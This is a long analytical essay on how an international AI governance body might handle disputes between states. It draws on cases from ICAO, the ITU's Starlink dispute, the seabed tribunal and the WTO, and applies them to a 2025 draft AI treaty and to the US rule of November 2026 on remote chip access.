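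A finished ruling can help governments negotiate. In July 2026 a panel reported on China's complaint about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles. China and Türkiye have since asked the other members to postpone adopting the report until 17 December so that they can keep talking. Both governments know what the panel found, and they can still reach a deal before the ruling takes effect or either side appeals to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

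## Can the body that sets the agenda also judge disputes fairly?

A body that funds research has its own interests in its members' disputes. Suppose one state pays a fifth of an AI body's budget, and a rival accuses that state's companies of distillation based on a test the body funded. The body may lose the money if it upholds the accusation, and it admits to having funded poor research if it rejects the test. Even if its staff are honest, the losing state would have a reason to doubt them.

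WAICO's Council chooses the projects, so if members ever brought it their complaints, it would have more trouble judging them fairly than a WTO panel, where outside experts hear each case.

The harm also depends on whether members ask the body to judge disputes or to mediate them. No party wants a judge who favours the other side, but there is a serious argument that some mediators work better if they lean towards one party.

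### Should a mediator be neutral?

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) used a bargaining model to argue that a neutral mediator may be useless for the important job of warning a state that its opponent will fight.

A variation on the earlier example of states A and B shows why. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so a fight is worth 0.5 to A on average. B is either tough and would also lose 0.1, or weak and would lose 0.3, but A does not know which. To avoid a fight, a tough B will let A have up to 0.7, and a weak B will let A have up to 0.9. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That beats a safe demand of 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and the two fight 40% of the time.

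Now a mediator joins the example. It has talked to B in private and is right nine times in ten about whether B is tough. If the mediator cares only about peace, it will tell A that B is tough whatever it thinks, to get A to demand 0.7, which never leads to a fight. A knows this, so it ignores the warning and demands 0.9.

A mediator that wants A to do well, by contrast, tells A when it thinks B is weak, because A can then expect 0.86 from the larger demand instead of 0.7. A can therefore believe the mediator when it says B is tough. The risk of a fight falls from 40% to about 6%. The mediator must favour A strongly enough to accept that remaining risk to get A a larger share. A mediator that favours B would always call B tough, so A should ignore that mediator too.

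Kydd used the example of the Falklands crisis of 1982. Argentina presumably would not have seized the islands if it had known that Britain would fight. The US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, then warned the Argentine junta that Britain was serious, but Haig represented Britain's closest ally and the junta did not back down. In 1999 the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted terms for ending the Kosovo war from Finland's president and a Russian envoy. Russia was much friendlier to Serbia than NATO was, which may have made the message more believable, though ten weeks of bombing probably did more to persuade him.

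Statistical studies give some support to the idea that biased mediators can be effective. In 2009 the political scientist Isak Svensson compared peace agreements reached with neutral and biased mediators in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Agreements with biased mediators more often contained detailed arrangements that researchers associate with lasting peace, such as power-sharing. Svensson argued that neutral mediators want the war to end quickly and accept a less detailed deal, while biased ones make sure the text protects the side they favour. A 2008 study by Burcu Savun found that a mediator's bias and its information about the parties both helped predict successful mediation in international conflicts.

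These results may be due more to the aid or weapons a mediator can offer than to its credibility. Mediators with close ties to one side often have such things to offer, as the United States did when it mediated between Israel and Egypt at Camp David in 1978. Svensson's sample also included only signed agreements, so it cannot show whether biased mediators fail more often to get a signature. In 2006, Kydd reached a different conclusion about mediators who must persuade each side that the other will keep its word. A strongly biased mediator is bad at this because it would vouch for its friend whether or not the friend could be trusted.

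An AI body that depended on both American and Chinese money would, like a mediator who only wants peace, want disputes to end so that both governments kept paying. Each government would therefore have reason to discount its warnings. A body close to China could probably convince Beijing that Washington was about to impose sanctions over distillation, but it could not reassure Washington about what a Chinese laboratory had trained on. Two envoys, each trusted by one government, might therefore do better than a single neutral official. Such closeness to one side would not help a judge, whose ruling has to be tolerable to the state that loses.

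### Governments as judges in aviation

At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, the same governments make policy and judge disputes. Its Council adopts the technical standards for international air travel. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty of 1944, the Council also decides disagreements about the treaty that states cannot settle by negotiation. The Council's jurisdiction is compulsory, so one state can start a case without the other's consent. A state cannot vote on its own dispute, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept.

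The Council consists of 36 states, which ICAO's members elect every three years. Their delegates are mostly diplomats and aviation officials who take instructions from their governments. A decision needs a majority of the whole Council, or 19 votes, so abstentions make a complaint harder to win. On paper, members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a government that does.

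In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, cut ties with it and closed their airspace to its aircraft. ICAO gave technical help fairly quickly, coordinating extra routes over the international waters of the Gulf that summer, but the legal case was slower. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council in October, and the four states objected that the airspace closure was a small part of a political quarrel that an aviation council had no authority to judge. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objection by secret ballot and gave no reasons.

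The four appealed, and the International Court of Justice unanimously dismissed the appeal in July 2020. It held that the Council may consider matters outside aviation if that is necessary to decide an aviation dispute. The court also found that the Council's procedure had not been fundamentally unfair, since the objections raised legal questions that the court could answer. But it added that it could better review future decisions if the Council gave its reasons. The Council never ruled on the merits, because the four states reopened their airspace in January 2021 as part of a wider political settlement.

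A court can correct a mistake of law this way, but would find it much harder to repair a poor investigation of the facts. That matters more for the Council's decision on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022 under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia lost its Council seat later that year and stopped taking part in the case in 2024.

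On 12 May 2025 the Council upheld the complaint. ICAO (2025) said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The case had taken 38 months.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025, objecting to the Council's jurisdiction, choice of law, findings of fact and procedure (AP, 2025). Russia also called the ruling politically motivated and said the ruling relied on an investigation run by an interested party, the Netherlands (Meduza, *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025).

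Russia's complaint has some basis. The Council has no criminal investigators, and a Dutch-led team that also included Australia and Ukraine ran the main criminal inquiry. The voting ban covers only the parties, so the British and German delegates could vote even though citizens of both countries had died. But in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights separately held Russia responsible for the crash, which makes it difficult to dismiss the result as Council politics. The appeal has still been useful to Russia, because the Chicago Convention suspends this type of decision until the appeal is over.

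Professional judges would be fairer than delegates, but they favour their own countries too. In a 2005 study of votes at the International Court of Justice, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges favoured the states that had appointed them and states about as rich as their own. Judges voted for their home country about 90% of the time. An AI tribunal should therefore not let judges hear complaints against their own countries.

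### Independent engineers and Starlink

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, has experts rather than delegates hear disputes. States elect the 12 members of its Radio Regulations Board, who must act independently of their governments and stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country. The Board also approves the detailed rules that ITU staff use to apply the radio treaty, so it both makes policy and hears disputes.

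Iran has complained to the Board since March 2023 about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink has no licence in Iran, but Iranians use smuggled terminals to get around censorship and internet shutdowns. Under the radio rules, a terminal may transmit only with the permission of the country it is in. Iran's complaint is mainly against Norway, which registered the Starlink network with the ITU. The United States has registered other satellite systems that support the network.

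ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records most of the case:

| Meeting | What the Board decided | What the other side did or argued |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | It asked Iran for evidence and reminded Norway of the rules | Norway did not answer a follow-up letter before the next meeting |
| October 2023 | A ban in Starlink's terms of service is not enough, and the terminals must be disabled | Starlink disabled the terminals that Iran had identified, but its service still worked in Iran |
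| March 2024 | Starlink shows users in Iran a warning in Persian, so it seems to know where they are | The United States said that checking every terminal's location was impracticable |
| July 2025 | The rules imply a duty to disable terminals remotely if the operator can | The United States disagreed with this reading |
| November 2025 | Starlink had recently located and disabled over 2,500 terminals in another area | Norway was unwilling to force Starlink to act without an explicit rule |
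| March 2026 | Norway is breaking the rules, but the Board has no power to suspend the frequencies | Norway sent no reply, and the United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate |

In July 2026 Iran again asked for the frequencies to be suspended. Neither Norway nor the United States replied, and the Board repeated that it could not suspend them. By then the Board had considered the case at 11 meetings and noted no progress, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). It will report the problem to the world radio conference in 2027, where governments could add an explicit duty or a penalty.

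Iran has meanwhile gone back to ordinary diplomacy. It summoned the Norwegian ambassador on 4 October, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). An Iranian official told the ambassador that the Board's decisions oblige Norway to act, PressTV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) reported. Starlink has disabled the terminals that Iran had identified but has done very little else that the Board asked for.

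The Board has more power over its own register. At the July meeting it ordered staff to delete the frequencies of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1. The staff had asked China to prove that a satellite was still using them and got no answer after two reminders. The rules allow deletion in that situation, but no rule allows it on the grounds that a network serves unlicensed terminals. An AI body could similarly withdraw its own grants or computing time fairly easily, but a decision about a company's conduct would depend on that company's government.

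The Board's record suggests that independent experts can rule against powerful states, even when the ruling favours an unpopular one. The Board also criticised Iran several times for not explaining its own efforts to find the terminals. The Chinese frequencies were deleted even though the Board's vice-chair, Jianjun Cheng, is Chinese.

Norway's legal objection deserves more sympathy than its silence. In 2025 the Board acknowledged that the duty to disable terminals was implied rather than stated. The Board's reading is sensible, because a licensing rule has little effect if an operator can see unlicensed terminals and leave them on. But no independent court automatically checks such a reading, and a state that dislikes it can say the Board has invented an obligation. The United States made a similar complaint about the WTO's appeal judges.

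### Separate judges for the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives rule-making and judging disputes to different institutions. The International Seabed Authority writes the rules for mining the seabed beyond national waters and signs contracts with the companies that explore it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes about this work. The tribunal's 21 judges choose the chamber's 11 members from among themselves, so the Authority does not pick the judges who hear its cases. A company with a contract can sue the Authority directly.

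The first such cases came in 2026. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts with the Authority through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. In 2025 it also applied for permits covering many of the same areas from the United States, which has not joined the Convention. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was still complying with its contracts, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Authority had a clear interest in the outcome, because companies would need the Authority much less if they could get permits from the United States.

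The subsidiaries sued on 30 May 2026. In its application, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (2026) accused the Authority of failing to give it due process, transparency and fairness. The chamber held a hearing on 2 July and issued temporary orders on 18 July, only seven weeks after the companies filed. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) explains that the chamber let the inquiry continue but set procedural safeguards for it.

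The Metals Company welcomed the orders and stressed that they were unanimous, according to Ocean News' *Tribunal Rules ISA Must Honor TMC Contractor Rights in Seabed Dispute*. The 11 judges included a Russian and a Ukrainian. The Authority replied that the merits were still undecided, as Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders* reported. The two accounts are compatible, because the chamber decided only how the Authority must treat the companies while the case continues.

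The chamber was quick partly because it already had judges and rules of procedure, though a final judgment will take longer. Under Article 189 of the Convention, the chamber cannot replace the Authority's discretion with its own or strike down the Authority's rules. This is a useful limit for an AI body to copy. A court could then decide whether reviewers with a conflict of interest had rejected a project, but not which project to fund instead.

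Splitting the roles did not bring the United States into the system. The chamber can protect a company from unfair treatment by the Authority, but it has no power over an American agency that issues permits for the same seabed. An AI tribunal would likewise have no power over a country that stayed outside the treaty.

### Four safeguards for an AI body

These cases suggest four ways to protect an AI body's judgments from its other interests, each with some cost:

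| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate organ for judging | The people who fund projects also decide disputes about them | Setting it up takes time, but a standing bench can then act quickly | The judges do not work with AI every day |
| A roster of outside judges | The body's staff judge their own work or their main donors | Choosing judges and checking their interests delays each case | Many of the best researchers have worked for the companies involved |
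| Recusal, meaning that a judge with a stake steps aside | A judge favours a country, employer or funder | Finding a replacement can delay a case | The person who steps aside may know the technology best |
| Appeal to another court | One panel's mistake or bias decides the result | Appeals can add years and may suspend the ruling | Appeal judges may know less about AI than the first panel |

A separate organ would do little to make rulings fairer if the agenda-setting Council could cut its budget after an unwelcome ruling. The founding treaty could fix the organ's funding for several years at a time and give judges long, non-renewable terms, so that they do not have to please governments to be reappointed.

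Recusal would also have to cover more than nationality. A French computer scientist with shares in an American laboratory could have a larger stake in a distillation case than an American professor without any. Someone who invented the disputed test, or received a grant from the body to develop it, could also have a stake. But if the rules excluded everyone who had ever worked with a major laboratory, the roster might contain very few people who could follow the evidence. A more practical rule would exclude people with current or recent ties and require the rest to disclose older ones.

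An appeal is most useful on questions of law and procedure, where the second court doesn't need to repeat the technical work. The treaty could set a deadline for the appeal and let the first panel's factual findings stand in the meantime. Without these rules, the losing state could delay the whole process by appealing, as Russia has with the MH17 decision.

The body's own researchers should still take part in these cases, because they may understand the disputed technology better than anyone else without a commercial interest in it. They could appear as witnesses to explain a test they developed, and experts for both governments could question them about its error rate and try it on models whose training history is known. The judges would then decide whether the test was good enough, so the researchers would not have to rule on their own work.

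## What powers and procedure would it need to settle a dispute over AI?

An AI body could settle a serious dispute only if the accused state could not stop the case from starting or block it halfway. Governments rarely give up that much control, and they would be especially reluctant over chips they consider vital to their security. The founding treaty therefore has to specify exactly what the body may do without governments' permission.

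In 2007 the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that only about half had a dispute clause. States were more likely to include one when they faced uncertainty, had a strong incentive to cheat, or might later want to go back on a promise.

An AI treaty would involve all of these problems. A government cannot see what a foreign laboratory trained on, its own companies can gain by quietly copying, and it may regret a promise to sell chips once the chips become more powerful. Koremenos's findings suggest that states signing a serious AI treaty would probably want a dispute clause. The findings are weaker evidence that states would use it, because the sample covers only what treaties contain. By 2023, nobody had used the arbitration clause in nuclear safeguards agreements.

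### The choices in a dispute clause

| Question | Answer that leaves states more control | Answer that gives the body more power |
|---|---|---|
| Which disputes may it hear? | Those about the treaty's own rules | Any dispute over AI between members |
| Who must consent? | Both sides, each time | Every member, once, on joining |
| Can companies take part? | Only through their governments | They can bring and answer cases |
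| Who finds the facts? | Each side presents its own evidence | The body's investigators collect it |
| What happens to secrets? | A state may withhold them | An independent examiner sees them in confidence |
| How fast must it act? | The parties set the pace | The case moves on when a deadline passes |
| Can it act before a ruling? | It can ask for restraint | It can order restraint |
| What remedies can it use? | Recommendations | Compensation or loss of benefits |
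| Can the loser appeal? | Yes, on everything | Only over serious defects in the procedure |

Giving the body a wide remit would avoid arguments about whether it can hear a case, but its judges would often have no agreed rule to apply. For example, states have not agreed in any treaty on whether distillation is wrongful. Limiting the remit to disputes covered by agreed rules would solve this problem but exclude many of the disputes that matter most.

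The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, under which India and Pakistan share six rivers, sorts disagreements by type. A joint commission handles routine questions, a neutral expert decides technical ones, and arbitrators hear legal disputes. In 2007 the neutral expert, the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, approved most of India's design for the Baglihar dam but required the dam to be 1.5 metres lower, and both governments accepted his decision. In an AI case, an expert could decide whether one model had learned from another, and arbitrators could decide what the copier's government owed.

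The treaty must also say who decides which procedure a dispute goes to. In 2016 India asked for a neutral expert on two other dams, while Pakistan wanted arbitrators. The World Bank, which helps with appointments, let both proceedings go ahead in 2022, and India boycotted the arbitration.

States will accept a body more readily if each case requires their consent, but then the accused state can refuse. If they consent to binding rulings in advance, they will probably demand exceptions. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets states exclude disputes over military activities from its binding procedures, and China did so in 2006.

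Under compulsory conciliation, a commission can hear a case even if the accused state objects, but both sides are free to reject its proposals. Timor-Leste started the first such case under the law of the sea in 2016, against Australia, which had withdrawn disputes over its sea boundaries from the binding procedures in 2002. Australia argued that the commission had no authority, but kept taking part after losing that argument. The two governments signed a boundary treaty in March 2018. The procedure may not be the only reason they did, because Australia was also under pressure over allegations that its spies had bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet office.

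If companies had to bring complaints through their governments, the governments could filter out weak ones, but they could also trade away good ones. Washington, for example, might drop Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba in return for lower Chinese tariffs.

Letting companies sue governments directly creates a different problem, because companies may restructure just to bring a claim under a particular treaty. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary, then used a Hong Kong investment treaty to challenge Australia's plain cigarette packaging. Arbitrators dismissed the case as an abuse of the treaty, but only after four years. An AI company with subsidiaries in several countries could try the same thing. A reasonable compromise would let companies request an inquiry into the facts and require them to answer its questions, but let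 only states ask for a ruling.

The body would need the fewest resources to establish facts if it let each side present its own evidence, but this works badly when one side holds most of the evidence. Judges can partly make up for this by accepting indirect proof. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. Albania said it had known nothing about the mines. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled its waters, and concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known.

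A distillation case would be similar, since the accused laboratory controls its training records. But indirect proof is riskier there, because text written by Claude is all over the internet and a model could pick up some of its habits without anyone copying it deliberately. Investigators with access to the records could tell much more reliably whether the copying was deliberate.

A state may withhold evidence because it would hurt its case, or simply because it is secret. In the Albanian case, Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, and the court did not hold this against it. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges took a stricter view in 1999, after Canada refused to give a panel details of its support for aircraft sales. They held that a panel may infer from such a refusal that the missing information would have hurt the refusing side's case.

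An AI body should probably have this power but use it only after offering a safe way to show the evidence. For instance, a laboratory might have to withhold logs to protect its customers' private conversations. If it also refused to let an independent examiner read them on its premises, the judges would have more reason to be suspicious.

**Speed and interim measures.** A deadline is useful only if missing it has a consequence for the state, such as the case moving to the next stage without it. Even a quick case may outlast a contract to rent chips, so the body may need the power to order the parties to pause the disputed activity until the case ends.

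In November 2013 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and its crew. It acted a month after the Netherlands asked, without waiting for the arbitrators who would decide the case, and required the Netherlands to provide a €3.6 million guarantee in return. Russia boycotted the hearing and denied the tribunal's authority, though it dropped the charges under an amnesty the next month. A guarantee would also suit AI cases, because a state that wrongly blocked a rival's data centre could cost the centre's owner a lot of money.

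**Remedies.** Besides withholding its own grants and computing time, the body could order compensation. Compensation is better suited to harm that has already happened, but it can take a long time to collect. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 over two destroyers damaged by mines, and the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992. Harsher penalties might deter more violations, but they also give the accused state more reason to fight the inquiry from the start.

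An appeal that reheard the whole case could last until much of the technical evidence was out of date. At the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, a committee can annul an award for serious defects, such as a corrupt arbitrator or a failure to give reasons, but cannot substitute its own decision. This narrower review looks more suitable for AI, although the winner may have to start again if the committee annuls the award.

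### The 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains what is probably the most detailed dispute procedure for AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation which argues that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. The proposed treaty would ban large training runs until developers could make such systems safe. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would check compliance.

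Articles X and XI set out what happens when one member suspects another:

| Step | Time limit | Can a Council member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The complaining state notifies the accused state, the Council and the head of the technical body | None | No |
| The accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | No |
| The accused state clarifies the matter | 5 days | No |
| The Council helps to clarify and judge the complaint | None | Yes |
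| The Council approves a challenge inspection | None; the state must then give access within 24 hours | Yes |
| The Council finds a violation and chooses a response | None | Yes |

The possible responses include extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware and a call for sanctions. All of the Council's "proactive" decisions, including decisions to inspect, need consensus. Since the United States and China are its first members, and Article XI does not require an accused member to step aside, either could block an inspection of itself.

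Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Their draft also lets the accused state approve the inspectors and limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. These limits protect states from harassment, but they also give a guilty state more ways to delay.

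Scher and colleagues defend the Council's design mainly on political grounds. They think that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. They expect each country to run its own checks through its intelligence services rather than rely on the Council alone. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

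If those checks produced credible evidence of work on superintelligence, Article XII would allow a member to take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting. Scher and colleagues chose five days, half the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit, because digital developments spread quickly. But they set no deadline for the Council to make that ruling.

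The design makes some sense for a danger that both countries consider catastrophic, since neither would want the other to feel cornered. It suits ordinary disputes much less well. A state cannot credibly threaten to bomb a data centre over a refused chip licence, so a veto would usually end the matter. Other members would also have good reason to worry about their secrets. Inspectors may pass on only relevant information, but the technical body cannot withhold any of it from the United States or China.

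One provision that would be useful in a less drastic treaty lets the head of the technical body change certain limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The same rule could govern interim measures. An official could order a short standstill without waiting for governments to agree, and governments would know when it would end.

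### Two earlier proposals

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, thought an AI organisation would eventually need binding powers to settle disputes, because they expected states to be tempted to break the rules and violations to be hard to detect. But they wanted the organisation to begin informally, with recommendations and standards. They thought states would not hand over decisions touching on national security, and that nobody yet knew enough about AI to write good binding rules.

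They pointed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which took almost half a century to develop into the World Trade Organization. That is too long to wait for a ruling on chips. The case for starting informally has also changed since 2020. Governments now know fairly well what they disagree about, so ignorance is a weaker reason for delay, but they are at least as reluctant as they were then to let outsiders judge security measures.

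*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposed a separate Adjudicator. It would hear disputes between states and send its findings, with any recommended remedies or penalties, to a political Council. It could also hear cases from countries without adequate laws on who pays for harm caused by AI.

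This proposal separates the judges from the governments that choose the joint laboratory's priorities. It also has an advantage over the 2025 draft, because the Adjudicator's finding would remain even if the accused state persuaded the Council to reject a penalty. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who call their recommendations preliminary, leave open how the Council would vote, how long a case could take and whether the accused state must consent. Most of the difficult bargaining would be over these details.

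### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is a good test of these procedures because the US and Chinese governments disagree about both the facts and the law. Before then, Chinese companies could lawfully pay for hourly access to Nvidia's top chips in Thailand, Malaysia and some other countries, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

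The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in a client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers anywhere in the world now need a US licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

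"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip has 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which prevents an operator from splitting a large customer between several buildings.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. The US government says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the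 rule until 19 January.

China objected the day after the announcement. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry*). Global Times reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation".

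Beijing has been more cautious in practice. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The extension brings the suspension into line with other parts of the trade truce, which run until 10 January. China has a lot at stake, since the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

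### Where the case would stall

Suppose China had complained about the rule on 19 November, the day it took effect. Each procedure would stall at a different point:

| Procedure | Where it stalls | When, if every deadline holds | What would keep it moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | After the panel's report | Around the end of 2027 | Making the report final when no appeal judges are available |
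| 2025 draft treaty | At the Executive Council | 24 November 2026 | Independent judges whom neither side can veto |
| Voluntary mediation | At the invitation | 19 November 2026 | A duty to take part in conciliation |

At the World Trade Organization, China would have to wait 60 days, until 18 January 2027, before asking for a panel. The United States could object once, so the panel would probably start work around the end of February, after the licence deadline for existing data centres. The organisation has no procedure for interim measures, so China could not ask it to suspend that deadline.

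The panel should take nine months at most, so its report would be due by late November 2027. If it took as long as the panel on South Korean washing machines, the report would arrive in April 2029. The United States could argue throughout that the security exception covers the rule. If it lost, it could appeal to the appeals bench, which has no members.

If panel reports became final whenever the bench had no judges, China would at least get a ruling, though it might lose. China's case is also legally awkward, because the chips go to countries such as Malaysia and the discrimination concerns the nationality of the data centre's customers. Malaysia could more easily argue that American exporters now need licences to ship chips there but not to some other countries. But Malaysia depends on those chips and may not want to antagonise the supplier.

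Under the draft treaty, the case would start much faster. The United States would have to acknowledge China's complaint within 36 hours and explain the rule by 24 November. China could then take the complaint to the Council, where the United States could block any decision.

The Council would need neutral members or, preferably, a separate panel of judges. Making the accused state step aside would not solve the problem. With only two members on the Council, China would then be the sole judge of its own complaint, and if both stepped aside, nobody would be left to decide.

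Even independent judges might find no violation. Under Article VI, the technical body must presume that it should approve chip sales between members, but the article does not require any member to sell chips or rent them out. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues discuss remote access only for countries outside the treaty, and suggest that members could ban such access. China would need a clear rule on access as well as a better procedure.

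The treaty's inspections could still narrow the dispute. If inspectors already monitored the chips in Malaysia, they could check for large training runs, and Washington would have less reason to fear secret ones. The inspectors would learn less about whether a Chinese customer was using a smaller model for military work.

Because mediation is voluntary, the United States could decline, without giving a reason, any Chinese invitation to the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. The two governments could still talk directly, and Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December. But direct talks would have no third party to test each side's claims or propose terms.

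Under compulsory conciliation, a commission could start without American consent. It could ask both governments for the text of the understanding that China says Washington broke. It could also ask the Malaysian and Singaporean governments to let experts check who rents the chips in the relevant data centres on their territory. That would give it some evidence even if Washington refused to cooperate.

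The commission would also need to hear from the right American officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Zhou Mi, a Chinese commerce ministry researcher quoted by The Straits Times, has remarked on the "different practices" of American agencies.

The conciliators could then propose a specific exchange, which either government could refuse. Washington might extend the February deadline for data centres that let outsiders verify their customers, and Beijing might keep the minerals pause in place for the same period.

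## Why would powerful states join such a body and comply with it?

The United States and China could each refuse to join an AI body, or join it and ignore its decisions. A coalition can offer benefits and threaten penalties, but most of these work better on states that are behind in AI than on the two that lead.

### What a coalition can offer or take away

A state will usually keep a rule if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a state, and the body has a 50% chance of detecting it and cutting off the state's access to shared chips and models. A follower that values this access at 30 expects to lose 15 by cheating, so it complies. A leader with better chips and models of its own might value the access at only 5. It expects to lose 2.5, so it cheats. Better inspections would not deter the leader, because it would lose only 5 even if it were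 certain to be caught. To deter it with a 50% chance of detection, the coalition would have to add sanctions that make it lose more than 15 on top of the lost access.

A rival can often threaten a leader with a larger loss than the body can. If the violation would also release the rival from its own limits, and the leader would lose 25 as a result, the leader's expected loss rises to 15 and it complies.

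The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on this kind of bargain. They estimate that if the United States stopped advancing its AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a pause makes sense for Washington only if Beijing pauses too. Other states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and might face economic sanctions if they stayed out. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

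| What the coalition offers or imposes | Effect on followers | Effect on China | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Strong | Strong, because US controls leave it short | Weak, because its own companies design the best ones |
| Access to models | Strong | Fairly weak | Weak |
| Research results | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, if other states must trust the result |
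| A vote | Strong | Moderate | Weak without extra votes or a veto |
| Suspension | Strong if they use the body's chips or money | Fairly weak | Weak |
| Sanctions | Strong | Moderate, and costly for the states that impose them | Moderate, but few states would dare |

The best inducement for China is chips, but only a coalition that includes the United States could offer the most advanced ones. The United States would then have to supply a rival with chips it now restricts.

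A coalition without the United States would still have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 showed that Washington will bargain when it needs supplies. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American protection, and would hardly risk it to enforce a ruling on AI.

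The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both methods successfully. It restricted members' trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The United States was easier to persuade because its largest producer expected to sell the substitutes, an advantage that a treaty limiting American AI companies would lack. Ho and colleagues thought that shared access to advanced AI might encourage states to join a system of rules, but they called the idea speculative.

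### Should judges depend on the parties?

A powerful state may also stay out because it distrusts the judges. In 2005 the law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argued that international tribunals work better when they depend on the disputing governments, as when two states appoint arbitrators for a single case. Those arbitrators will get no more work if they ignore what both sides want. Judges on a permanent court are freer to follow their own ideals or favour other states' interests, so Posner and Yoo expected governments to disobey or avoid such courts.

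They compared arbitration with the International Court of Justice, the trade system, human rights courts and several other tribunals. They looked at how often states used each one, whether losers complied, and whether the treaty behind it succeeded. They found no sign that independence helped. They treated the European Union's court and the European Court of Human Rights as special cases, because European states were unusually integrated.

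Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year that those two courts were too successful to set aside, and that Posner and Yoo had left out other independent courts. They also argued that a good compliance record may only mean that the cases were easy, since states choose which disputes to send to arbitrators. In their view, independent judges make a government's promise more believable because the government cannot control them later. Governments can still restrain a court by choosing its judges, limiting its remit or rewriting the treaty.

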